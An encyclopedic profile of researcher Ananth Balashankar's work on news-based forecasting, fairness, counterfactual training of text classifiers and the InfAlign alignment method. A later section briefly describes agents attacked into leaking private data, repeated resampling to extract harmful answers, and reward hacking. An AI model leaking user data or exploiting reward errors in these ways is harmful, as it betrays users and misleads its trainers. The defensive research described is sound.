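# Ananth Balashankar's work on robust classifiers and inference-aware alignment

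## Career and early work on news prediction and fairness

Ananth Balashankar is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works on keeping models accurate and safe once people use them. With Ziteng Sun, Balashankar is joint first author of InfAlign (2025), a method that trains a language model for the way developers and users will sample its answers. Balashankar's earlier research, nearly all of it with co-authors, includes forecasting share prices and food crises from news, proposing a fairness goal for unevenly represented groups, and training text classifiers on altered copies of sentences.

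### Career

Balashankar studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, under Niloy Ganguly, and then spent three years as a software engineer at Google, in Mountain View and London, working mostly on recommendations in the Google Play app store. Balashankar then took a doctorate at New York University, supervised by Lakshminarayanan Subramanian with Alex Beutel as second adviser, and was also a student researcher at Google from 2019 to 2022. The thesis, "Enhancing Robustness through Domain Faithful Deep Learning Systems", which the dblp bibliography dates to 2022, won the university's prize for the best dissertation in computer science.

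At Google Research, Balashankar next worked on the robustness of the classifiers and language models behind YouTube advertising, the Bard chatbot and AI-written search results. As of October 2025, Balashankar's homepage listed a current position as senior research scientist on DeepMind's generative-AI safety and alignment team in New York, and contributions to the post-training of Google's language models Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from raw text. Balashankar appears to have made no public statements on AI risk or policy outside the papers.

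### When the training data differ from the data that matter

Most of the papers address the same problem, a mismatch between the kind of data a model is trained on and the kind it is later used or judged on.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as comments into toxic and harmless. Researchers can measure its accuracy separately on a slice, a subset of the data such as all comments that mention one group. Suppose a classifier labels 970 of 1,000 test comments correctly, but 25 of its 30 mistakes are among the 50 comments that mention a religious minority. Its accuracy is 97% overall but only 50% on that slice, which is no better than a coin toss.

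A likely cause in such a case is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction on the training data but does not determine the right answer. If most training comments that named the minority were insults, a classifier could learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity, then wrongly flag a greeting in which a member of the minority used it. Balashankar's later work directly targets such patterns using counterfactuals, which are copies of an input with one attribute changed. In his early work, the problem took two other forms. A forecast learned from past years has to hold in later ones, and a classifier trained on everyone has to work for groups about which the data contain very different amounts of information.

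### A graph of words that predict other words

In *Identifying Predictive Causal Factors from News Streams* (2019), Balashankar, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to find links between news topics from word counts over time and to use those links to forecast share prices. For example, a burst of articles about recession may come a few weeks before a burst about market volatility, even if no article mentions both. Methods that learn from words appearing side by side miss this connection.

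They relied on Granger causality, a statistical notion from economics. A series x Granger-causes a series y if the past of both together predicts y better than the past of y alone. In its simplest form an analyst fits

y(t) = a + Σ wᵢ · y(t−i) + Σ vⱼ · x(t−j) + noise

once with the x terms and once without, and tests whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. The name promises more than the test delivers. Balashankar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Inference from News Streams*, give the example of monsoons, which set off malaria outbreaks some weeks later. Add umbrellas to the example. Their sales jump as soon as the rain starts, so umbrella sales Granger-cause malaria, and yet a ban on umbrellas would prevent no infections. A common cause that acts on two things at different speeds is enough to fool the test. The authors concede this, and defend predictive links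 as a guide to which experiments are worth running, much as web companies use hunches from their logs to choose what to try out on users.

To build the graph, the team first chose a vocabulary. They dropped words that appeared on more than half of all days or in fewer than 100 articles, kept names and event words such as "flood" and "election", and added common pairs such as "fuel price", which left about 39,000 terms. They then turned each term into a time series of its daily counts, each divided by the term's total count over the whole period.

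Testing every ordered pair of terms would take some 1.5 billion tests. Instead the team used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of its coefficients and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. For each term y, with x standing for the values of all terms over the previous 30 days, it finds the weights w that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·x − y)² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Every term left with a non-zero weight gets an arrow pointing to y, labelled with the delay in days at which its weight is largest. Because the candidate terms compete in a single regression, a common cause that the newspapers also report has some chance of displacing the umbrella sales. A cause that they do not report has none. A final step groups the terms into 50 topics and deletes arrows between topics that have few links for their size.

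The team forecast a share price by treating it as another node in the graph and using the words with arrows pointing to it as features. These words included "healthcare", "HBO" and "cloud" for Amazon, and "unfriended" and "troll" for Facebook. A regression then predicted the price from past prices and the past frequency of those words.

The first test covered ten stocks, with 2010 to 2012 for training and 2013 for testing. The root mean squared error, an average that weights large misses heavily, was 0.020 one day ahead and 0.021 five days ahead. An earlier method by Dongyeop Kang and colleagues, which extracts explicit cause-and-effect statements from text, had errors of 1.96 and 5.25. Balashankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the Lasso, which lets each node have as many incoming links as the data support, whereas the older method fixed the number at ten.

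There are reasons to doubt that gap. The paper gives no unit for the errors, and if 0.020 is a fraction of the price, it equals 2%, about the same as the method's result in the team's longer test. The error also barely grows between one day and five, which is odd because price movements accumulate.

In the longer test, covering 2010 to 2013, the team chose the predictive words on one part of the series and fitted their weights on short, separate windows, so that the same data was not used for both steps. With 100-day windows and a correction for sudden spikes, errors on nine shares ranged from 1.61% for Yahoo's successor to 4.80% for Microsoft. These settings did not improve every forecast, as Microsoft's error had been 3.03% with 50-day windows and no correction. A more serious limitation is that neither test includes a forecast from past prices alone. Yesterday's price is already a good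 guide to today's, so the results don't show how much the news contributed.

The team also checked the links themselves, using a graph of 7,190 terms built from 1.5 million *Times of India* articles. They picked out 56 cases in which an article explicitly stated a cause, with words such as "caused" or "due to". In 67% of these cases, an arrow joined the two terms directly, and in the rest a path connected them through one intermediate term. The graph has only about 2.6 arrows per term, so few of these matches are likely to be due to chance, although the matching was loose ("price" could count as "price-hike"). The check shows that the graph contains many known causal links, but not what share of its 18,541 arrows are causal, which an experimenter looking for new hypotheses would want to know.

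### Forecasting food crises

Food crises provided a better test of the same idea. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, whose assessments aid agencies use, grades districts in 37 countries on a five-step scale: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. Forecasts usually rely on data about conflict deaths, food prices, rainfall and vegetation, which often arrive late or not at all. In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) asked whether newspapers mention the causes of food crises sooner.

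They collected 11.2 million English-language articles published between 1980 and 2020. Using software that labels the parts of a sentence by their role, they picked out phrases that articles linked causally to famine or food insecurity, such as "floods" and "pests". Adding near-synonyms and phrases from expert studies brought the list to 1,949. For each district, they computed the monthly share of articles that used each phrase. A Granger test on data from July 2009 to July 2010 then cut the list to the 167 phrases that helped predict the grade. All the test periods came later, so the model was never tested on the data used to choose its inputs.

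The forecasts covered 1,162 districts in the 21 countries with complete conventional data. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For forecasts three months ahead, the network's own experts had an error of 0.1892 on the five-step scale. The model had an error of 0.1486 with conventional indicators, 0.0989 with news instead, and 0.0819 with both. Every version also received the district's grades for the previous six quarters, so news improved the forecasts beyond what that history could predict. The share-price tests lack this comparison, so these results are much more convincing. News still improved the conventional model's forecasts 12 months ahead.

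Aid agencies most need to know when a crisis will begin. The team counted an outbreak when a district rose to "crisis" or worse for at least two consecutive periods, and set each model so that 80% of its alarms were right. The model using only conventional data predicted 1,145 of 1,852 outbreaks (62%), and the model that also used news predicted 1,677 (91%). The combined model would also raise roughly 420 false alarms.

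Descriptions of this work, including the one on Balashankar's homepage, often give a 32% improvement in accuracy. The figure comes from an earlier version, *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2021), which used a linear model on 15 countries. In that version, the share of outbreaks caught rose from 54% to 86%, a gain of 32 percentage points in recall, not overall accuracy.

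One episode suggests why news helps. The Somali district of Jamaame went from "stressed" to "emergency" by July 2011. Articles linking the district to violence began to increase five months earlier, but official data recorded no conflict deaths there until the summer of 2012. When the team removed the conflict phrases, the model failed to predict the crisis. A similar example, of a drought in an Ethiopian district, is weaker evidence because the district's grade rose in July 2010, within the period the team had used to choose the phrases.

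The forecasts are more accurate where there is more news coverage, which is a weakness because reporters may be scarce or censored in the places most at risk. Balashankar and colleagues simulated the loss of the ten largest news sources, which supplied 38% of all articles. The error rose from 0.0819 to 0.1137, still well below the conventional model's. This suggests that the forecasts can withstand the loss of big publishers, but it is less reassuring about districts with no English-language coverage.

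### Pareto-efficient fairness

Classifiers also run into problems when their data is more informative about some groups of people than others. In a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients, chest pressure and pain radiating to the left arm helped predict heart trouble in white men, but no symptom helped predict it in white women. A classifier trained on those records could be accurate for the men but useless for the women. It could then meet a requirement of equal accuracy only by getting worse at diagnosing men, which would not help any woman.

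While interning at Google, Balashankar worked with Lees and other colleagues on *Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data* (2019), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper proposes a different target, Pareto efficiency, a term borrowed from economics. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no other available classifier is more accurate for every group, and the Pareto curve is the set of all such classifiers. In the paper's artificial example, the best classifier with equal accuracy scores 0.60 for both groups, while a classifier on the curve does better for both, scoring 0.71 and 0.63.

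Hu and Chen (2020) raised a similar worry in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proving that for a common type of classifier, tightening an equality constraint can leave both groups worse off. They measured welfare by how many people receive the favourable decision, such as a loan, rather than by accuracy, so their result supports the general point but does not show that this particular remedy works.

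A curve has many points, and some are extreme: the classifier that is best for one group and dreadful for another may well lie on it. The authors describe their choice as the point on the curve closest to equality. Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, give the full method. For each group g they take the accuracy f(g) and the best accuracy known to be achievable for that group, f_opt(g), and define the group's shortfall, or Pareto error:

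ε(g) = 1 − f(g) / f_opt(g)

Training then minimises

L = L_ce + λ [ α Σ |ε(g)| + (1 − α) Var(ε) ]

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss. The sum moves each group towards its own best performance, and the variance penalises differences between the groups' shortfalls. λ sets the overall weight on fairness, and α divides that weight between the sum and the variance.

As a made-up example, suppose the best achievable accuracy is 90% for group A and 70% for group B, and there are three classifiers to choose from.

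| Classifier (invented) | Accuracy A | Accuracy B | Shortfall A | Shortfall B | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% | 63% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| Balanced | 81% | 66.5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0006 |
| Lopsided | 90% | 56% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |

Balanced has the lowest fairness penalty whatever the value of α, and it is more accurate than Equal for both groups. But Equal, which has no gap in accuracy between the groups, has the same variance as Lopsided, which has a gap of 34 points. "Closest to equality" therefore means that each group falls equally short of its own best accuracy, which is very different from what most people would take it to mean.

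In practice, nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for each group. The algorithm estimates it by training a separate model on each group alone, and uses that model's accuracy as the group's initial benchmark. It then trains one joint model on all groups. If the joint model beats any group's benchmark, the algorithm raises that benchmark and restarts training, repeating this until no group exceeds its benchmark.

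The paper also offers a theorem based on H, a measure of how far the target and the group membership pull a classifier in different directions. If H approaches 1 and convexity assumptions hold, training converges to a Pareto-efficient point at which every group does at least as well as under any strictly equal classifier. The convexity assumptions don't hold for the neural networks used in the experiments. H is also defined as the average, over all inputs, of the distance between the predicted probability and the decision threshold, with the distance counted as zero unless the fairness constraint flips the decision. With the usual threshold of one half, that distance never exceeds one half, so H cannot approach 1 and the theorem's condition cannot be met.

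The case for the loss function rests on experiments that compared it with a baseline that has no fairness term, a penalty for unequal accuracy, and an adversarial method that tries to erase group membership from the network's internal representation. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict a person's income bracket, Balashankar and his co-authors looked at four groups defined by race and gender.

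| Method on Adult | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| Equality penalty | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.806 | 0.778 |
| Adversarial | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.780 |
| Pareto-efficient | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.797 |
| No fairness term, small network | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.809 |

The top four rows are the paper's main evidence, and they show gains for every group, even over the baseline. The bottom row, from a separate comparison of network sizes in the same paper, weakens that evidence. A plain network with a single layer of 64 units and no fairness term roughly matches the Pareto-efficient model and beats it for the two worst-served groups. Using the Pareto-efficient loss with that small network lowered accuracy for all four groups. Much of the headline gain may just reflect a large baseline that had trained badly.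 The overall accuracies are also puzzling, because the paper gives 0.678 for the new method, which is lower than the figure for any of its four groups and so can't be an average over them.

On two other datasets, the method was more accurate than two competing fairness methods but less accurate than the unconstrained baseline. Its accuracy on a German credit dataset was 0.711, compared with 0.696 and 0.694 for the competing methods and 0.749 for the baseline. On heart-attack data, its accuracy was 0.879, compared with 0.870 and 0.837 for the competing methods and 0.939 for the baseline. The paper does not report accuracy by group for either dataset, so it is unclear whether every group gained.

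A Pareto-efficient classifier can leave large gaps between groups. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge this objection and respond that they search only within acceptable bounds of fairness, that the variance term discourages lopsided solutions, and that domain experts should set the weights. This only partly answers the objection, because the loss does not limit the gap in accuracy. On the Adult dataset, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 10.6 points for the baseline, 13.8 for the Pareto-efficient classifier, and 7.8 under the equality penalty.

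The benchmark's more serious weakness is that it can hide poor performance for groups about which the data contain little information. Such a group gets a low f_opt, so a model that serves it badly shows almost no shortfall. The women in the emergency room are the extreme case. If the best known accuracy for them is no better than a coin toss, a model that guesses at random meets the benchmark. The authors recognize this problem and ask whether anyone should build a classifier from such records at all. They also concede that every group needs enough examples to estimate its benchmark, a condition that soon fails once race, gender, age and other attributes combine to define smaller groups.

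## Training text classifiers on counterfactual examples

The work on Pareto-efficient fairness changed only the goal of training. In later papers on text classifiers, Balashankar and colleagues at Google also changed the training data by adding altered copies of sentences.

Counterfactual data augmentation is older than these papers. To stop a classifier from treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity, a developer copies each comment that names a group once for every other group, swaps in that group's name, keeps the label, and adds the copies to the training data. Every group then appears in the same mix of toxic and harmless sentences, so its name no longer helps prediction. Other counterfactuals are edited to change the correct label. For example, changing "a well-made film" to "a badly made film", and the label from positive to negative, teaches a film-review classifier which word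 determines the sentiment.

Swapping names doesn't capture the other differences between comments about different groups, and less restricted edits need new labels, which cost money. Balashankar and colleagues wrote a paper on each problem.

### Separating attacks from descriptions

In *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish "directed" comments, which attack a group, from "descriptive" comments, which describe how others treat it. Their example of a descriptive comment reports that people label transgender rights activists extremists. The comment is harmless, but the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, marked it as toxic.

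Some groups receive more directed comments than others. If comments about women are mostly directed and comments about men are mostly descriptive, a classifier trained on swapped names may learn to ignore intent along with gender, even though intent helps determine whether a comment is toxic.

Their three-part method, RDI (Reweight-Direct-Indirect), fine-tunes a trained classifier on template sentences that cover every combination of group and intent.

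Reweighting is meant to even out the mix of intents between groups. A sentence about group A with intent z and correct label y gets the weight

w = P(z | group B, y, error) / P(z | group A, y, error)

where "error" restricts the count to comments that the original classifier got wrong. Suppose descriptive comments make up 60% of the harmless comments about women that it wrongly flagged, and 30% of those about men. A harmless descriptive sentence about women then gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and a harmless directed one gets 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The authors liken this to boosting, a technique that concentrates training on a model's mistakes. But in this example the formula halves the weight of descriptive sentences about women, which caused most of the wrong flags.

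The direct part deals with the group. Let f(s) be the classifier's raw score for a sentence s, before conversion to a probability, and let s′ be the same sentence with another group in it. Training shrinks the average gap

G_group = mean |f(s) − f(s′)|

The indirect part deals with intent. Let s″ be a copy of s in which a change of intent also changes the correct label, and let f_y be the score for the original label y. Training enlarges

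G_intent = mean [f_y(s) − f_y(s″)]

so that the classifier's confidence in the old label drops when the intent changes. The paper's own equation has the score for the opposite label in the second position, which would reward the classifier for doubting the correct answer on s″. This is probably a misprint, since the stated aim is to make the classifier more sensitive to intent.

The combined loss is

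L = α · L_ce + (1 − α) · (G_group − G_intent)

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss on the reweighted sentences, and α sets its importance relative to the two gaps. G_intent has a minus sign because training minimises L.

The team tested RDI on Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million online comments, about half of which are labeled with the groups they mention. They generated 130,721 counterfactuals from templates and used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They measured AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

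Overall AUC was 0.52% higher than for plain BERT. On comments about individual groups, the gains ranged from 1.98% to 6.98% and were largest for Black people. Only some of these gains were statistically significant. The paper's text lists the male, Jewish, Muslim and Black groups as significant, and a chart also marks disability.

The 6.98% gain is relative to plain BERT, although the abstract describes it as an improvement of up to 7% on "existing robustness methods". The strongest competing method also used counterfactuals and shrank the group gap, but ignored intent. RDI did better than that method on descriptive comments about most groups, but worse on directed comments about women, LGBT people and disabled people. This is a serious drawback, because directed comments include the attacks that moderators most want to catch. The breakdown by intent is approximate, because the dataset has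 no intent labels and the team relied on the predictions of another model, which was 94.3% accurate.

The team also removed one part of RDI at a time. All three contributed, but removing the group gap part hurt the results most. That part came from earlier work by Sahaj Garg and colleagues.

AUC is also an awkward measure for this problem because, within a slice, it depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier could raise the score of every comment about Muslims by the same amount without changing its AUC on that slice, but it would then flag more harmless comments at any fixed threshold. A higher AUC on a slice therefore doesn't show that fewer harmless comments about that group are flagged as toxic.

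A second test involved linking pronouns to the people they refer to. In "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending", "his" refers to the nurse, as "her" would. The right answer should not depend on gender or on stereotypes about professions, so the team reversed the third part of RDI to shrink the change in score instead of enlarging it. They measured the correlation between a pronoun's gender and the professions the model links it to, as well as F1, which combines the share of the model's links that are right with the share of true links it finds.

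| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Gendered correlation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Augmentation and group gap | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Tuned dropout | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| RDI | 0.95 | 0.11 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the correlation just as much but lowered F1 by five points. RDI avoided that trade-off, which makes this a clearer success than the toxicity test.

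### Labelling edits that may change the answer

RDI requires someone to know which second attribute matters and to write templates for it. Polyjuice, a text generator by Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, can produce more varied counterfactuals. It edits sentences in eight ways, such as adding a negation, changing a quantity or deleting a phrase. But such edits can change the correct label. "This movie is great" is positive, while "This movie is supposed to be great" is not. Keeping the old label would train the classifier on an error, and using the classifier's own prediction as the new label would repeat its existing mistakes.

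Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, train a second classifier, h, to do the labelling:

y′ = h(x, x′, y, f(x), f(x′))

Here x is the original sentence, x′ is the edited one, and y is the known label of x. The first classifier's predictions for the two sentences are f(x) and f(x′), and y′ is the label that h assigns to x′. Since h is given the correct label for x, it only needs to learn when an edit changes that label. For example, it can learn from a few human labels that f mislabels the edited sentence when someone inserts "supposed to be".

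The team also looked for edits that would be especially informative. They used a standard measure of uncertainty, which runs a classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off and computes

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 bits for a fully certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50–50 one. If two runs put the chance of a positive label at 95% and 5%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each run's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71. If both runs put the chance at 50%, the score is 0. Edits on which the runs confidently disagree therefore score higher than ambiguous ones. In the best-performing version, the team also tuned Polyjuice to generate more high-scoring edits.

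They tested the method on judging the sentiment of film reviews and on deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For each task, they trained h on 100 human-labeled edits and used it to label 900 more. They then trained f, a version of RoBERTa (BERT's successor), on all 1,000. On held-out edits, f was about as accurate as when it was trained on 1,000 human labels.

Most of the reduction in error came from the 100 human-labelled edits. On film reviews, the average error across the eight types of edit was 19.2% without counterfactuals, 5.0% with only those 100, and 1.9% with the other 900 as well.

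The team also left out one type of edit at a time. When they withheld it only from h, the error on that type stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%, so h could label types of edit it had never seen. When they withheld it from f as well, the error rose to between 5% and 13%. This was still lower than the 17% to 21% without any counterfactuals, but f learned much less about edits missing from its training data.

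The team next tested f on text from outside its training domain. They trained it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and measured its errors on six other datasets.

| Test data | No counterfactuals | Pairwise method | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 15.7% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Amazon clothing reviews | 20.0% | 12.9% | 11.7% |
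| Twitter posts | 15.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| IMDB, edited by experts | 7.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| IMDB, edited by crowd workers | 13.5% | 9.9% | 9.5% |

Good labels were essential. When the team assumed that edits other than negations left the label unchanged, errors rose on all six datasets.

The abstract reports a 14–21% reduction in errors in both the May 2023 preprint and the published version. The figures in the table work out to a larger relative reduction of 22–36%, or 2.0–7.1 percentage points. The 14–21% range roughly matches the results on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon for a version of the method without active sampling, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.

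Two gaps in the tests make the gains harder to interpret. The authors did not test the effect of adding 1,000 ordinary labelled reviews, so some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. They also did not check the quality of the edited sentences or their labels. One of their examples, "A dog is embraced by the dog", is labelled "positive" even though it does not read like a film review.

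### Mixed evidence on new domains

Other researchers disagreed about whether counterfactuals help on new kinds of data. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the training data with counterfactuals while keeping its size fixed, which tests whether a counterfactual helps more than an ordinary example. BERT's F1 fell on data like the training set but rose on data from other sources, from 0.83 to 0.85 for sentiment, 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism, and 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. Edits that directly targeted the concept, such as changing the gender words in a sexist comment, worked better than general edits such as adding a negation.

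Joshi and He (2021) reached a more negative conclusion in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on a new dataset after training with counterfactuals, compared with 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Counterfactuals helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

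Their explanation is that edits teach a model to rely on the words people change and neglect the words they leave alone. If every edit changes "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to use only the verbs and miss a change from two children to three. Joshi and He proved a version of this for a simple linear model in which the edits change only one of two sets of useful features. Under their assumptions, augmentation makes the model worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, where signal is measured by the squared length of the features' mean.

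Edits can also create new spurious correlations. People often turn a true statement into a contradiction by adding "not", so a model may learn that "not" signals a contradiction. On examples where this shortcut fails, accuracy was 55.7% with counterfactuals in the training data and 63.3% without them.

The pairwise results are compatible with both studies. Balashankar and colleagues used only 1,000 counterfactuals, within the range where Joshi and He saw a benefit, and covered eight types of edit. They also found that training helped much less with edit types missing from the training data. The choice of task may matter too, because the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words, while changing almost any word can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

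All these experiments used BERT, RoBERTa or simpler models. Joshi and He found a slight benefit for BERT but a loss for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### Safety classifiers and agents

Balashankar and co-authors later applied similar ideas to deliberate attempts to fool a model. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, added synthetic training examples modelled on sentences that people had written to mislead a classifier. Accuracy on two later rounds of human-written sentences rose from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%, although the writers had not had a chance to adapt to the improved classifier. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, considered a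 new safety rule with only five known violations. Adding the 100 most similar examples from existing rules, and tuning only a small set of parameters, raised AUC on toxic comments from 0.69–0.78, depending on the rule, to 0.86–0.92. The work then moved to agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser. Wang, Li and colleagues, including Balashankar (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained an agent together with a model that tries to make it leak private data. On unfamiliar web tasks, leaks fell from 19% to 12% and task success rose from 31% to 48%, averaged over several attackers. Most of the rise in task success came from ordinary practice, since an agent trained without an attacker reached 44%, but that agent still leaked data 19% of the time. On AgentDojo, a separate safety benchmark, leaks fell only from 6.3%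 to 5.4%. Other groups continued to train attackers and defenders together in 2026. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, extended the approach to a wider range of agent tasks, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack.

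## How InfAlign trains a model for the way it will be sampled

A classifier gives one answer for each input, but a language model draws its response at random. A developer can therefore draw several responses and keep the best, and an attacker can keep resampling until a harmful one appears. Standard alignment training optimises for a single draw. InfAlign changes the training reward to account for how the model will be sampled.

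### RLHF, win rate and best-of-N

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three basic steps, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process.

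Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out as follows. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

A lead of one point means people prefer y 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. The formula only compares responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not share a scale, and a score of 3 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

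The model before the last step is the base policy, π_ref. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The last step looks for the aligned policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the base policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

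It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty helps the model keep its fluency and other abilities, and it limits reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward model instead of improving the responses. The number β sets its strength. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If one response has a reward β higher than another's, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other.

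Researchers often judge an aligned policy by its win rate, which is how often its responses beat the base policy's, with ties counting half, so the base policy has a win rate of 50% against itself. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that win rate suits reward models better than average reward does, because developers train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons.

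Best-of-N is a popular way to improve a model's responses without further training. The developer draws N responses, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Worst-of-N keeps the lowest-scoring one instead. It represents what an attacker gets by asking for a harmful answer N times.

### Why the best model depends on how it is sampled

Consider two models, leaving the KL penalty aside. Model A always gives an answer at the base policy's 60th percentile, meaning that it beats 60% of the base policy's answers. Model B gives the best possible answer half the time and the worst possible answer the other half. These are their win rates when both they and the base policy go through the same procedure:

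| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.6 = 60% | 0.5 = 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.6⁴ = 13% | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% |
| Worst-of-4 | 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% | 0.5⁴ = 6% |

Under best-of-4, A gains nothing from its extra draws because they are all equally good, so it wins only if all four of the base policy's answers fall below the 60th percentile. B wins unless all four of its answers are bad. Under worst-of-4, A wins if at least one of the base policy's four answers falls below the 60th percentile, whereas B wins only if all four of its answers are good.

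A developer who compared single samples would choose A. That is the better choice for a chatbot that has to withstand repeated attacks, but a serious mistake for a coding assistant that writes four programs and keeps the best.

### Turning the goal into a reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, make the procedure part of the training goal. They write T for an inference-time procedure, which turns a policy π into a new distribution T_π over final answers. InfAlign then looks for the policy that maximises

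W_T(π ≻ π_ref | x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where W_T is the inference-time win rate, the win rate after both policies have gone through T. The KL penalty still compares the policies before the procedure. This is deliberate, since people will also use the model in other ways, and training against repeated attacks should not ruin its ordinary answers. If the penalty compared the final answers instead, a change of variables would turn the problem back into standard alignment.

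The new goal is harder to optimise than average reward. Under best-of-4, the value of one response depends on the other three, so no fixed score for each response adds up to the win rate. Lemma 1 nevertheless guarantees that some transformed reward R makes ordinary RLHF produce the right policy. The proof takes a policy π* that already solves the problem and defines

R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

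Substituting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF policy cancels π_ref and leaves π*. For example, if π* makes a response three times as likely as π_ref does and β is 0.1, the reward for that response is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11.

The argument is correct, but using it as a training method would be circular, because calculating R requires the policy that training is supposed to find. The argument would also hold for almost any other goal. The abstract's claim that RLHF with a transformed reward is optimal "for any inference-time decoding procedure" relies on this lemma, so it is much weaker than it may sound.

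Theorem 1 gives more information about R. If T responds smoothly to small changes in the policy, the best policy and its reward must satisfy two equations:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

R(x, y) = ∂W_T(π ≻ π_ref | x) / ∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π*

According to the second equation, a response's reward is the rate at which the inference-time win rate would rise if the policy made that response slightly more likely. The reward therefore depends on what the policy already does. If almost every set of four answers already contains an excellent one, making excellent answers more common adds little to the best-of-4 win rate.

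Balashankar and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough to guess a reward, calculate the best policy for it, use that policy to update the reward through the equations, and repeat. First, calculating the derivative involves a sum over all possible responses, and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Second, it is unclear whether this procedure would reach the best policy, because the equations are conditions that the best policy must meet but that other policies may meet too.

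A later method partly overcomes both problems. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) estimate the derivative from a few sampled responses, eight per prompt in their experiments, and update the estimate throughout training. They prove that with exact updates the method converges to the best policy for best-of-N and similar procedures. The proof treats training as a search over probability distributions, which is simpler than a search over a neural network's weights.

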